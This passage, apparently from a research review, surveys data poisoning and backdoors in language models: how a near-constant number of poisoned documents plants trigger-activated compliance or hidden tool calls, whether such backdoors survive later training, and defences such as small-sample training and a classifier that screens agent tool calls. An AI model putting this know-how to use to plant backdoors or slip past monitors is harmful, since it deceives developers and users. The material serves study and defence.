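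The last experiments are closer to supervised learning because they used supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on requests paired with the responses they want. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in poisoned examples in which the request came with a trigger and the response complied. When they increased the number of clean, harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work hardly changed. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The models still refused harmful requests that came without the trigger.

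### What this means for budgets given as percentages

A set of 250 documents is 0.25% of a dataset of 100,000 but 0.00025% of one of 100 million. If 250 poisoned documents are enough in both cases, the percentage reflects the size of the dataset more than the difficulty of the attack. A developer who felt safe because no outsider could control 0.1% of the larger dataset would have ruled out only attackers who control at least 100,000 documents. Experiments on backdoors should therefore report the number of poisoned examples as well as their share.

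Clean data may not dilute a backdoor if the trigger never appears in it, because no clean example then contradicts the poisons. In this case, the budget ε cancels out of the formula that Wang and colleagues give for a perfect learner. The formula doesn't explain why 100 documents failed, since it leaves out how many steps a real model needs to learn the pattern.

Attacks on overall accuracy differ because clean examples contradict the poisons. Kearns and Li's limit depends on the poisoned share, and in Yu and Sakuma's experiments with the older methods, a network recovered most of its accuracy when a fifth of the images were left clean. The near-constant number is evidence about triggers and should not be applied to every kind of poisoning.

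A defence may still be possible even if a constant number of poisons is enough for an attack. A constant number meets Gao and colleagues' condition for learning from labelled examples, and their simplest defence was to train on a small random sample. If 100 million documents included 250 poisons, a 1% sample would contain 2.5 of them on average, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests, but the developer would have to give up 99% of the training text.

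### Replies and follow-ups in 2026

Anthropic described the result as less useful to attackers than it might seem. In its view, attackers' main difficulty was always getting any chosen page into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how comments planted in web discussions can get into pretraining data, which requires surviving both crawling and the developers' filters. A newsletter's summary of the paper gives an estimated inclusion rate of about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset. Automated commenting might make such a large operation feasible.

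*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out two limits of the 250-document result. The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, is much simpler than finding private data and sending it to someone, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones. The result therefore makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that so few documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model.

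Two later studies tested more harmful behaviour in agents, language models that operate software tools. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion parameters, across 161 fine-tuning runs. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. Near the minimum number of poisoned examples, whether the attack worked depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not indicate the outcome. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model also misbehaved without the trigger, so the backdoor was no longer hidden.

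The defence in *SilentCall* checks the agent's actions instead of its training data. A classifier examines each tool call and passes the most suspicious ones to a second model, which judges whether they fit the user's request. On 10,007 calls, the defence caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the harmless ones. The second model examined 42.9% of the calls, which could be expensive in regular use.

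Souly and colleagues had not tested whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that such backdoors can survive later training on clean data, and that their success rate rose steadily as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Leading models are orders of magnitude larger, and nobody has yet confirmed that the trend continues at their scale. The planted action was a fixed piece of text, so the experiment leaves open whether an attacker could plant commands that adapt to each system. It also leaves open whether the backdoor would survive the extra stage of training on high-quality data that many developers now add after pretraining.

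### What practitioners and NIST report

Survey evidence on the threat is thin. According to EPFL, a Swiss university, an industry survey from May 2020 found that practitioners saw a dire need for better protection of machine-learning systems. This finding reflects how prepared they felt and doesn't show how often anyone had poisoned their data. The survey also predates the wide use of large language models.

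In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues state that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. They also accept Carlini and colleagues' conclusion that someone with little money could control part of a public dataset. The two statements are compatible because an attacker who controls some of a dataset's images still needs a developer to download them, train on them and use the model for something the attacker cares about.

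The taxonomy recommends ordinary security measures as part of the defense, such as restricting who can change the training data and keeping verifiable records of where the data came from. These measures would help a company that labels its own files more than one that trains on data from the open web.

### Why there are so few confirmed cases

Poisoning may be rare because attackers have easier options. Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against antivirus products and disguise them until they pass. A criminal who uses one finds out immediately whether a file evades detection, whereas a poisoner has to wait for the victim to retrain the model and may never learn whether the attack worked.

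Attempts may also fail more often than they succeed, because developers filter web text, limit the influence of individual users and train their models further on trusted data. The four campaigns against Gmail are consistent with this explanation, as Bursztein reports no damage from them. But a company has little reason to publish its failures, so a lack of reported damage is weak evidence that there was none.

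Successful attacks may also go unnoticed. Han and colleagues report that 48 professional annotators, who inspected examples from 16 attacks, missed most of the correctly labelled poisons and did little better than chance. Someone who sees a single wrong answer from a poisoned model will usually take it for an ordinary mistake. Even Carlini and colleagues' search, the most systematic of those described here, covered only two datasets and one way of poisoning them.

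Poor detection explains the lack of reported backdoors better than it explains the lack of reported accuracy loss. If poisoning often made deployed classifiers useless, their operators would notice the failures, even if they blamed something else. A backdoor, however, can remain in a model for years without affecting its results on ordinary tests. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces a poisoned model's misbehaviour back to the training examples responsible, but investigators can use it only after someone has noticed the attack.
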